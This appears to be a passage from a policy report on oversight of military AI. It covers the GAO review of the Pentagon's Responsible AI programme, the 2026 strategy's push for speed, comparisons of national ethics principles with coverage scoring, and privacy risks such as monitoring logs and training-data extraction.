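| Does anyone monitor the detector? | A plan to do so | Last month's log, the last real alarm and what the unit did about it |

The main American check of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office published on 14 October 2026. A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill had called for a review of Responsible AI, the defence department's programme for putting its ethical principles into practice. Most of the public findings are of the weaker kind.

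### Whether the principles bind anyone

The 2020 principles are department policy, not law, and the Responsible AI Toolkit is voluntary. The secretary of defense adopted the principles in a memorandum. In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a second memorandum, which added six "foundational tenets" on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort". Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the department "has signaled" that the tenets "should be implemented".

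Officials can't simply ignore a memorandum from the secretary. But the principles are so general that a breach would be hard to prove, and they don't specify a penalty. A later secretary could also replace them with another memorandum without asking Congress.

Their force depends on the type of system. Directive 3000.09 makes them binding for AI in the weapons it covers. For the hypothetical detector on an unarmed surveillance drone, the team would have only the memoranda and whatever its contract contained.

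An act of Congress is harder to set aside than a ministry's own policy. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Section 1533 of the annual defence act requires a team drawn from across the department to evaluate military AI systematically, with processes for reviewing and approving uses. ARI, an advocacy group, lobbied for the provision, so it has a reason to emphasise its importance. An assessor could test how much the provision matters by asking which uses the team has reviewed and whether it has rejected any.

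### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January from Pete Hegseth, the secretary, to senior leaders and commanders. The strategy aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum also redefines Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

That passage requires AI models to be free from ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers and from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. These conditions mostly concern what suppliers build into their models and contracts, whereas the 2020 principles mostly concern the department's own conduct, such as how it tests its systems. The passage doesn't mention security, testing, human judgement or the ability to switch a system off.

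Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for objectivity and make them a primary criterion for buying models, and 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language stops suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, which was the issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic, but still lets the department set its own limits. For example, a commander could approve the hypothetical detector only for daylight flights over open country.

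The orders to remove barriers may affect the principles more. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including security authorisations, testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. On a plain reading, it can waive the ethical principles and also the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which the directive's own waiver for urgent cases doesn't cover. The board can't waive the security duties that Congress imposed in the 2026 defence act.

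Because the board has the power to waive rules, an assessor can no longer rely on the text of a directive alone and should ask whether the board has granted the project an exception. The power itself is not evidence that the board has waived any particular rule.

The strategy also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this another primary criterion for buying. In that time a team has to receive the model, adapt it, test it and install it. This may be realistic for an office assistant that drafts letters, but for a model inside a targeting tool, a month of testing alone would use up the whole period.

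The measures of success also favour speed. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI, and must rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their mission. A serious failure might lower a system's measured impact, but Hegseth did not ask for a separate count of failures or of systems that meet the principles.

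The strategy never mentions the 2020 principles, so it neither repeals nor reaffirms them. It orders CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. Nine months later, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements the ethical principles, and listed no repeal in its history of the guidance since 2019. Judging by the public record, the principles probably remain in force as policy. An assessor should still check the guidance for implementing them, because the department could keep the principles while removing the procedures that put them into practice.

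### Who is responsible for them

Confusion over ownership began well before the new strategy. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of CDAO's work on AI governance. The evaluators had planned to examine both CDAO's policies and how it bought and developed AI, but they found so much unfinished policy that they examined only the policies. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence about whether any system met the principles.

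The department had created CDAO by merging four organisations, and the deputy secretary wanted a charter by 1 June 2022 that defined its role. Two years after that date, the charter was still a draft. More than 60 official documents still named the four old organisations as their owners, and the draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the amount of coordination required.

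As a result, CDAO and the office of the chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. A team that wanted to run the invented detector on a shared cloud service might not have known which office to ask.

CDAO disputed part of the evaluation, arguing that it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy. It later supplied the approved version, which satisfied the DoD Inspector General on that point. CDAO also asked the evaluators to attribute uneven use of AI to the department's "siloed" structure, but they refused because they had no evidence for this. GAO now cites a chartering directive as the source of CDAO's authority, so the charter problem has since been solved, at least formally.

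CDAO has clear authority but not enough staff. Its Responsible AI Division received permission in 2023 to employ 10 people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. Three people couldn't examine hundreds of projects in any depth, though the department doesn't expect them to. Under its plan, CDAO writes guidance, and the military services, commands and agencies (which the department calls components) carry out the work with their own people. Two other CDAO branches contribute, one by looking for gaps in policy and the other by sharing lessons from projects.

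The arrangement depends on good communication, which the department handled poorly. The Responsible AI Working Council, its permanent forum for the people doing this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide risk management project, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division apparently lacked the capacity to do this useful work and run the meetings as well.

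Officials from four components said that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have eased. For example, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while setting up its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO findings. The gap could also lead to inconsistent interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One service might then treat a retrained detector as a new system while another treats it as the old one.

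As of April 2026, nearly four years after the department published the plan, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete. The count is a rough measure because it gives easy and hard tasks equal weight. One of the first tasks components finished was appointing or hiring people to lead the rest. An assessor would learn more from a list of the incomplete tasks, since a missing training course matters less than a missing way to report failures.

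CDAO's reporting line also moved in August 2025, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering, who receives monthly figures on how quickly projects deploy AI. An official who thinks a test was too short may therefore have to complain to people whose results depend on speed. This doesn't prove that they ignore such complaints, but an assessor should ask whether the official could take the matter to someone outside that chain of command.

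GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Only eight days had passed, so this is weak evidence of neglect.

The department's mixed record on older recommendations is more informative. After a 2022 review, it set up an annual check on whether its AI strategy needed updating, which satisfied GAO. It has made less progress on a later recommendation to set a timetable for identifying who belongs to its AI workforce. In August 2024, the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but warned that it needed more money. By September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on this recommendation and another on organisations'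 roles in AI.

Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, made a similar complaint at a hearing in May 2025. He said the department had plenty of senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### The survey of ten projects

To examine individual projects, GAO surveyed 10 components about one selected use of AI each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

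Many of the ten uses are close to combat. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes sensors for the Army's planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that would find and track enemy drones. Other uses include target recognition on uncrewed naval vessels, AI agents for cyber operations, and software that helps the Space Force tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris. The Marine Corps is testing agents to help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters and nobody outside the unit could switch the agents off.

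The main answers were:

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Applying the governance tenet | All had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
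| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |

Nearly every component had an oversight committee or was creating one, but four projects had no requirement that the respondent could connect to the tenets. A committee may meet every month without changing what the developers build. The developers of the hypothetical detector would respond to a requirement that it flag fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, because the detector could fail a test of that requirement.

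Even so, the four projects with negative answers may have had safeguards. The detector's 1 per cent limit might come from the Army's ordinary safety rules, and a respondent who had never heard it called Responsible AI might answer that no requirement matched. Czyz also pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. A respondent could also make the reverse error and call a requirement "aligned" when it was too vague to test.

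The three who didn't know about monitoring may have been the wrong people to ask, or nobody may have decided yet. Either would be a problem in a project nearing deployment, because monitoring affects the design. If the hypothetical drone has no room to store the detector's marks, the unit can't compare them with confirmed outcomes later. The seven positive answers were expectations about the future, so they don't show that anyone is reading the logs.

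The answers about risk are hard to interpret, because a project that reports risks may be more dangerous than one that reports none, or its team may have looked harder. An assessor should be more worried when the team behind a target-recognition system says it found no operational risks than when it lists many.

GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. If GAO had drawn the ten at random and four lacked aligned requirements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all the department's uses lacking them would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. Because GAO selected the cases, even this wide range doesn't strictly apply.

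A random sample of about 77 of the 378 uses would be enough to estimate such a share to within 10 percentage points, but auditors would have much less time for each project. It might be better to keep the sample small and check records. For example, if a respondent expected monitoring, auditors could ask for one monitoring plan, one log and one correction that followed from the monitoring.

The components answered before Hegseth issued the January strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps, and the survey can't measure its effects. The council also didn't meet for most of that summer, which may partly explain why six of the ten wanted more sharing of resources and good practice. If GAO asked the same questions again in 2027, the changes in the answers would be more informative than the first results.

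Lessons from one project also don't reliably reach the next. In a separate review, GAO found that the federal agencies it examined, including the Defense Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. If a supplier's contract for the hypothetical detector omitted monitoring, the next team might sign a contract with the same omission.

### British and NATO oversight

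On paper, Britain assigns responsibility more clearly than the United States. Each Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure that their organisation has the processes, policies and escalation methods to show that it has addressed each ethical principle. An assessor can therefore ask for a named person in each organisation, which would be harder in the American system.

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of the officers' work. The ministry described the findings as a first step towards making AI part of ordinary business, and said that publishing them showed its commitment to transparency. Regular reports like this would let outsiders see whether the same problems came up each year.

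However, the ministry is reporting on itself. GAO works for Congress and can publish findings that embarrass the Pentagon, whereas a Responsible AI Senior Officer works for the organisation whose systems are being checked. A parliamentary committee could add some independence by questioning ministers and officers in public. It might learn most by asking how many projects an officer had stopped, delayed or sent to a higher level. If the answer were none, the committee would need to look at a few cases to tell whether every project was sound or the officers had little influence.

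NATO's members own most of the systems that its principles cover. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board gives them useful help, but that help isn't an audit. To check a member's drone, the board would need that member's test results and service logs, which many governments would hesitate to share even with allies. An assessor should first establish whether the board has seen evidence about a particular system or has only advised on general standards. If the member has certified the system, the certificate would be a good place to start, provided it identified the software version and the test conditions.

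### Whether oversight slows adoption

The Pentagon's leaders answer complaints about thin oversight by pointing to the risks of moving slowly. In the January strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he called it unacceptable that the department's staffing and committee work took months or years.

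The argument is strongest where delay is clearly harmful and mistakes do little damage. Soldiers who try a new tool in an exercise may find faults in days that a laboratory would miss, and the Department of War wants developers to collect their feedback and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. An office program that summarises maintenance records badly can be corrected the next morning, but a strike carried out with a targeting tool can't be undone. The strategy tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, but does not distinguish between these cases.

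"Imperfect alignment" is also ambiguous. In the speech, the phrase followed a complaint about committees, so Hegseth may have meant that officials needn't all agree before a project goes ahead. In AI research, though, alignment usually means that a system does what people want. Accepting a little disagreement among officials is ordinary management, but the case for it doesn't justify the much larger risk of accepting a weapon that doesn't quite follow its commander's intentions.

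Critics doubt that the department is balancing speed and governance well. On 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

GAO replies that responsible AI is itself a way to move faster. The department made the same claim in its 2022 plan, reasoning that people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. CDAO officials say the Responsible AI Division's task is to speed up adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring while reducing policy barriers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He also warned that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach soldiers when to rely on a system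 and when not to.

This is plausible, and it fits the reluctance of Israeli personnel to act on an AI tool's advice and the F-16 pilot's warning about unnecessary recoveries. Both cases suggest that soldiers won't fully use a system they distrust, but neither shows that an ethics office or a checklist creates trust. Soldiers may care more about whether the tool worked for the last unit that used it.

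The department could check the claim with figures that Hegseth has already told it to collect. If testing builds trust, units should adopt well-tested systems sooner once they are available and keep using them longer. Analysts would have to include the time spent on testing to see whether the whole process was faster. They would also have to compare similar systems, because a well-run team may both test more carefully and build a better product.

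## Comparing what the frameworks cover and omit

A ministry could meet every principle it had adopted and still overlook a serious problem that none of them covers. Researchers look for such gaps with a coverage assessment, in which they compare each document with a list of ethical concerns and record which ones it addresses. The method is simple, but most of its steps involve judgement and the results are easy to misread.

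### How a coverage assessment works

1. Choose the concerns. Researchers can take them from existing codes, from the law, or from their own analysis of what might go wrong.
2. Define each concern, so that coders (the people who classify the texts) can tell safety from security.
3. Code every document. A concern is explicit if it has its own principle, and implicit if it appears only in the explanation of another. NATO's governability principle is explicit, while Britain's equivalent is implicit because it comes under responsibility.
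4. Count how many documents address each concern.
5. Interpret the gaps. An omission may be an oversight or a deliberate choice, or another rule may already cover the subject.

Ideally, two people code each document separately and then compare their answers.

### The UN institute's study

Anand and Deng (2023) looked for AI principles in 193 states in *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, their study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. They found sets of principles in 26 states, none of them in Africa.

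They first drew a list of 18 concerns from the principles of 11 international bodies, including NATO, the EU and the World Health Organization. After reading the states' own principles, they added four more and merged proportionality into compliance with law. They also replaced reliability with three narrower concerns and sustainability with four. The final list has 26 concerns, coincidentally the same as the number of states.

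| Concern | Definition, in brief | States |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Avoid unintended bias | 25 |
| Safety | Avoid and address unintended harm throughout the life cycle | 20 |
| Security | Avoid and address vulnerabilities to attack throughout the life cycle | 19 |
| Human oversight, judgement or control | Includes detecting unintended consequences and deactivating systems | 19 |
| Resilience | Test that systems work as intended in the circumstances of use | 12 |
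| Data quality | Train on good data, remove corrupt data and check quality | 9 |
| Redundancy | Avoid over-reliance and be able to continue if the system fails | 2 |

Only the American and British sets were written for defence. The other 24 are national principles that don't exclude military use. Both defence sets mention security, so the other 17 of the 19 sets that mention it are general ones, written largely with civilian uses in mind. Because so few sets were written for defence, the low figure for redundancy is not evidence that armed forces neglect backup plans.

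The study may also have missed a set of defence principles. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) includes four that Singapore's defence ministry announced in 2021. Anand and Deng used Singapore's civilian framework instead, perhaps because the ministry called its own principles preliminary. They also set aside defence guidance from France, Australia and Canada, which took the form of road maps and assessment tools. They included civilian principles from Australia and Canada, but nothing from France.

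### Reading the counts

The study's definition of human oversight combines informed decisions about what to delegate to AI, the detection of unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. A state that requires human judgement but no off switch could still count, so the study doesn't show that 19 states require an off switch. The definition also closely follows the wording of the American governability principle, so the American text was almost certain to match it.

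Anand and Deng leave security out of their chart of the most common principles, so it is easy to overlook in the study. But in their full list, it ranks level with human oversight and ahead of three concerns that are in the chart.

A count measures whether a text mentions a concern, not how much it requires. Suppose one state writes that AI "should be secure", and another requires hostile testing before every release and that flaws be repaired within 30 days of discovery. Each adds one to the total for security. Researchers could instead use a graded scale, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for a requirement and 3 for a requirement with a measurable standard. The American security clause would probably get 2, because it requires testing but sets no pass mark. Grades would be more informative than a count but would give coders more to disagree about.

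A document's total also depends on how finely researchers divide the list. Sustainability counts as four concerns and security as one, so a code loses four points for omitting sustainability but only one for omitting security. Most assessors would want security to count for more than sustainability when the system is a weapon.

A list taken from existing documents can't show what all of them omit. Liivoja compared seven military texts and found that none lists predictability as a principle, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed it as a test of whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Predictability isn't among the UN institute's 26 concerns either.

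Comparing only defence documents reveals other gaps. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, CSET's study of American allies, Stanley-Lockman (2021) found that France and Australia included national control over technology in their approaches to ethics, while the American principles did not. She cautioned against treating a missing principle as a disagreement, since some allies were still working out their views.

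### Scoring the American principles

Anand and Deng publish totals but not the scores of individual states. The table applies their definitions to the American text.

| American principle | Concerns clearly addressed | Concerns open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility | Accountability |
| Equitable | Impartiality | None |
| Traceable | Traceability | Explainability, data quality |
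| Reliable | Safety, security, resilience | None |
| Governable | Human oversight, judgement or control | Risk-based approach |
| No single principle | None | Compliance with law |

A strict coder would find 7 of the 26 concerns and a generous one would find 12, but neither would find privacy, the most disputed omission.

The dispute is over whether the traceability principle covers data quality. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt's *Taming the Killer Robot* quotes the principle as calling for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The strict reading, that this does not cover data quality, is more convincing because the UN institute's definition requires developers to use good data and remove corrupt data, and a team could document its data fully without doing either. A more generous coder would argue that the point of auditing data is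 to find out whether they are good.

Similarly, even a generous coder should probably not count the governability principle as covering redundancy. GovTech Review's *US DOD adopts ethical principles for AI* quotes the principle as requiring "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems". Anyone who switches off a system will need another way to do its job, but the text doesn't require one.

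Two experts gave the American text different scores on compliance with law because they treat implicit mentions differently. Stanley-Lockman counted compliance in her comparison because she considered law implicit in all five principles. Liivoja left the same entry blank because none of the five is a separate principle of lawfulness, although he too thinks that they take compliance for granted.

The strict and generous coders would agree on 21 of the 26 concerns, or 81 per cent, but some of that agreement could be luck. If they had given out their 7 and 12 positive answers at random, the expected agreement would be:

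(7/26 × 12/26) + (19/26 × 14/26) = 0.518

A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (0.808 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) ≈ 0.60

Many researchers would consider 0.60 moderate agreement. Anand and Deng do not report an agreement figure, so it would be unwise to read much into small differences, such as 19 states for security and 18 for compliance with law.

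### The charge of vagueness

A framework can cover every concern and still not help engineers. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, report the common criticism that military principles, like civilian ones, are too abstract to guide design and use. They cite a survey in which students and professional software developers responded to ethical scenarios, and those who had seen a code of ethics gave much the same answers as those who hadn't.

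This finding is a good reason not to expect a published code to change behaviour by itself. It is weaker evidence about military principles, because the participants only answered questions. A military directive can stop a weapon from entering service, so the weapon's developers have a stronger reason to pay attention to it.

Taddeo and colleagues propose that an independent ethics board interpret the principles in three steps. The board would divide the AI lifecycle into stages, work out what each principle requires at each stage, and set criteria for balancing principles that conflict. Its members would include legal, technical and military experts, suppliers, civil society groups and organisations such as the ICRC. They argue that without such a board, developers might choose whichever interpretation suited them, or a ministry might leave hard ethical choices to staff who lacked the expertise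 to make them.

The paper illustrates the method with the British principles, but this can't show whether a board would improve real systems. The board's members are supposed to reach conclusions that every party could accept as fair, which may be difficult for a missile manufacturer and a humanitarian organisation. They would also need access to secret information. Britain's existing ethics panel is only advisory, so it meets only part of the proposal.

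### Matching principles to the purpose of use

In earlier work, Taddeo and her co-authors argued that ethical principles should depend on the purpose of a military action. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise her three categories of purpose. Support includes administration, supply and protecting networks. Non-kinetic action against an adversary includes cyber operations without lethal aims. Kinetic action means combat, including the use of AI to identify targets. Taddeo's paper covers only the first two and leaves combat for later work.

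The American principles are worded the same whether the hypothetical vehicle detector counts trucks in an army's own depot or proposes artillery targets. A team can't tell from the principles alone how much stricter to be in the second case.

A system's purpose can be unclear or can change, as when pictures from a surveillance flight later lead to a strike. Support systems can also be dangerous. A program that sends the wrong blood supplies to a field hospital could kill more people than a cyber operation.

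Risk may therefore be a better basis than purpose for adjusting requirements. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, recommend adjusting them to the likelihood and severity of ethical harm. The British directive JSP 936 already does something similar by requiring more senior approval for riskier uses. A ministry can keep its principles general if a binding directive adjusts them to risk.

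### Choices the principles leave open

Blanchard and colleagues identify five choices that principles don't settle: how to divide the lifecycle, whom to involve, what accountability should achieve, how to audit, and how much to disclose.

A team that divided the lifecycle into only design, development and deployment might forget about copies of the detector on retired or captured drones. If it used 50 stages, staff might stop taking the checks seriously. Internal auditors usually have better access to information, while external ones are more independent. Detailed test records help an auditor, but publishing them could help an enemy. When a ministry can't publish these records, the authors suggest it publish the criteria it used to balance openness against secrecy.

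Audits that rely only on numbers also cannot settle whether an outcome is fair. An error rate might show that the hypothetical detector rarely marks a civilian vehicle as military, but not whether it is fair that one village receives most of the extra surveillance flights.

Blanchard and colleagues find that existing guidance leaves much unresolved. The Pentagon's implementation plan doesn't explain what to do when principles conflict, so practitioners who may lack the expertise have to decide. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets include a question about whether a team has identified the stakeholders, but no criteria for deciding who they are. The Australian method doesn't show how to turn its broad ethical topics into requirements. The research received British defence funding, but the paper doesn't represent the Ministry of Defence's views.

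The paper appeared several months before JSP 936, which addresses part of the criticism. According to Liivoja, the directive requires teams to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and to show that the benefits justify any harm. This requirement establishes whose interests teams must consider, but not how much weight to give them.

Any one-page text would struggle to settle such conflicts. Blanchard and colleagues compare AI principles to constitutional principles, which also conflict and need interpretation. But courts interpret constitutions, and they publish their reasons and build up precedents. When a project manager decides that security should override traceability, the next team may never hear about it. A ministry could partly fix this cheaply by keeping a shared file of such decisions and the reasons for them.

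### Borrowing from civilian codes

Galliott and colleagues argue that military and civilian principles should be closely aligned because the technologies and risks are so similar. Self-driving cars and military drones both use computer vision, and both can fail because of biased data or make a fatal recognition error. Galliott and colleagues propose 11 principles for military AI, informed by civilian practice, as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons.

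Alignment would help suppliers that sell to both markets and give ministries access to civilian work on subjects that military codes rarely mention. Some of this borrowing already happens. Stanley-Lockman notes that Canada's defence department is subject to the civilian government's algorithmic impact assessment, and that an Australian method for military AI uses the civilian idea of contestability, which means that people can challenge an AI system's decision.

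Some civilian principles can't be transferred to military use unchanged. Nine states in the UN institute's study say that AI should not be developed to harm or deceive people, which would rule out most weapons and many decoys. Google's principles, published after the Project Maven protest, ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also say that the principles of avoiding harm and respecting individual freedom are difficult to apply in war.

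Galliott and colleagues are also optimistic about military testing, which they consider no less demanding than civilian testing in democratic countries. The GAO survey gives some reason to doubt this, since four of the ten projects it covered had no requirements aligned with the Pentagon's tenets.

### Principles and the law of war

Defenders of short principles can reply that the principles were never meant to stand alone, because the law of war and a ministry's own rules apply anyway. Liivoja tests the legal part of this reply by comparing each principle with existing law.

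| Principle | Nearest legal duty | What the principle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Take constant care to spare civilians, which is hard with an unreliable system | A direct demand for defined uses and testing |
| Governability | Avoid weapons whose effects nobody can limit, and call off attacks that prove unlawful | Unintended effects that are lawful, such as friendly fire |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm in attacks | Other kinds of harm, including harm outside attacks |
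| Traceability | No direct duty | Records that help to establish who was responsible |

The comparison helps an assessor judge how much an omission matters. If a text leaves out lawfulness, little changes, because the law binds the armed forces anyway. Leaving out governability would matter more, because no single rule of international law covers it.

Principles can also make the law look simpler than it is. It is easy to agree that humans remain responsible for AI, but criminal law has complicated tests for when a soldier or a commander is guilty. For this reason, Liivoja warns against putting a bare list of "-ilities", such as reliability, into a treaty. Singapore treats the reduction of bias as part of reliability and makes robustness a separate principle, while NATO treats robustness as part of reliability and makes the reduction of bias a separate principle. Both could sign a treaty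 that required "reliability" and mean different things by it.

The other half of the reply is that a ministry's own rules can fill gaps in the principles. The UK Ministry of Defence promised in its 2022 policy to keep applying its existing safety and regulatory regimes alongside the new principles. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects five principles to replace a safety manual, but it works only if the other rules exist, apply to the system in question and remain in force. For instance, the American directive on autonomous weapons can't fill any gap for the hypothetical detector while its drone is unarmed.

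An assessor can check the reply by listing every concern the principles omit and asking the ministry which rule covers it. For data quality, the Pentagon could point to the advice on training data in its AI cybersecurity guide. The assessor would then have to ask whether the detector's team had chosen to follow that advice.

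## Privacy in military AI principles

Privacy, meaning freedom from interference in private life, is the most disputed gap in military AI principles. Data protection is narrower and covers the rules for collecting, using and deleting personal data. A system can satisfy one without the other. If the owners of the hypothetical vehicle detector encrypted its video, limited who could watch it and deleted it on schedule, they would protect the data well. But a drone that circled one village for months would still intrude on the villagers' private lives.

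### Which frameworks name privacy

None of the five American principles or NATO's six mentions privacy. However, NATO's lawfulness principle requires AI to comply with human rights law where that law applies, and human rights law includes a right to privacy.

The British list has no privacy heading, but the explanation of its reliability principle calls for a robust approach to cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. Its placement alongside cybersecurity suggests that privacy here means a duty to guard data more than a limit on what the armed forces may collect.

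The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, published in July 2020, more clearly commits American intelligence agencies to following policies and procedures that protect privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. Several of these agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so their analysts work under a privacy commitment that the department's own five principles, adopted five months earlier, don't contain.

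India's 2024 framework for its armed forces, *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, makes privacy one of its five principles, alongside reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, and fairness. Its inclusion weakens any claim that privacy doesn't belong in a defence text, though it isn't evidence of how Indian forces handle personal data.

Australia's eight civilian AI principles of 2019 include "Privacy protection and security". But privacy is not one of the five main topics in its 2021 defence method, which are responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The workshop behind the method also produced a longer list of 20 topics, which includes "data subjects", the people whom data describe.

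| Framework | Written for | Where privacy appears |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, 2020 | Defence | Nowhere |
| NATO, 2021 | Defence | Only by implication, through human rights law |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Defence | In the explanation of reliability |
| US intelligence community, 2020 | Intelligence | In the text of a principle on respecting the law |
| India, 2024 | Armed forces | As one of five principles |
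| Australia, 2019 | Civilian use | As part of one of eight principles |
| Australia, 2021 | Defence | Not among the five main topics |

Anand and Deng found privacy in 17 of the 26 national sets of principles they compared, and data protection in 16. States that include privacy usually make it a separate principle. These figures mostly reflect civilian practice, because only the American and British sets were written for defence. Under the study's definitions, the American set would almost certainly not count as mentioning privacy, and the British set probably would. If so, 16 of the other 24 sets, or two-thirds, mention privacy, as does one of the two defence sets. Two sets are too few to show that defence ministries neglect privacy more than civilian governments do.

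### How military AI can harm privacy

The harm can begin with the training data. The developer of the hypothetical detector might start with a public model trained on internet photographs, including some of people who never expected their images to help train a military system. Targeting tools can use personal data more directly, for example by searching phone records or databases of suspected combatants.

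Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether commercial foundation models could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected their present use in surveillance and targeting. Nobody can reliably stop the personal information in a commercial model from contributing to such uses, including uses by an adversary. The paper concluded that it might be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial foundation models.

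The paper addresses military practice and the policy debate around it, not the wording of ethics principles. It is mainly a policy argument, so it can't show how often personal data from a commercial model contributes to a strike. Its remedy would also be expensive, because a ministry would need its own models. The Pentagon, by contrast, aims to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their release.

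Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, two researchers at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, make the criticism closest to the principles themselves. Their paper *Bytes and Battles* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls data "a severely underexplored issue" in most, if not all, discussions of how to govern military AI. None of the UN-led data governance initiatives it cites focused on military uses.

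They describe 11 data practices, from collection and labelling to transfer, archiving and deletion, and a ministry could set a rule for each. For the invented detector, a rule on transfer could stop the team from giving village video to an ally that would keep it indefinitely. Besides privacy, they worry about scarce, biased and poisoned data. A ministry could fix all three of those problems and still collect far more personal information than it needed.

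Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons threaten privacy both in development, when engineers may need surveillance data to train and test them, and in use, when a weapon may have to watch many people to find one target. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty, so adding privacy to a list of principles would not satisfy it. The argument is strongest for weapons that pick out individual people. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, needs hardly any personal data.

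Models can also reveal their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sending it queries. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so little of this was secret. But a model fine-tuned on intelligence reports might reveal an informant's name to someone not authorized to see it. Even if the original report were deleted, the name could remain in the model's weights. The hypothetical detector would reveal much less, because it outputs only marks and coordinates.

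### Monitoring logs as personal data

Governability requires monitoring, which creates records about people. The hypothetical drone takes 10,000 images a day. If the unit kept them all for a year, it would hold 3.65 million, with times and locations. Nobody trained the detector to identify people, but an analyst could find out who lived in a house by following the car that parked there every night.

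The unit could keep only the images that raised an alarm. With the original monitor, that would be 244 a day, or about 89,000 a year. It would also need a random sample of the rest to find vehicles the monitor missed. A 1 per cent sample would add about 36,000 images, bringing the total to roughly 125,000, or 3.4 per cent of the original number.

Deleting images would make civilian harm harder to investigate, because a deleted image might have explained a mistaken strike. A reasonable compromise would be to keep everything for a short period, such as 60 days, and then keep only the alarms and the sample. If someone reported harm during that period, the unit would preserve the relevant images. This would not help families who could report harm only months later.

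Another option is to record less. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's language model for national security users. A safeguard records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, though the government may be able to.

### How much the existing principles cover

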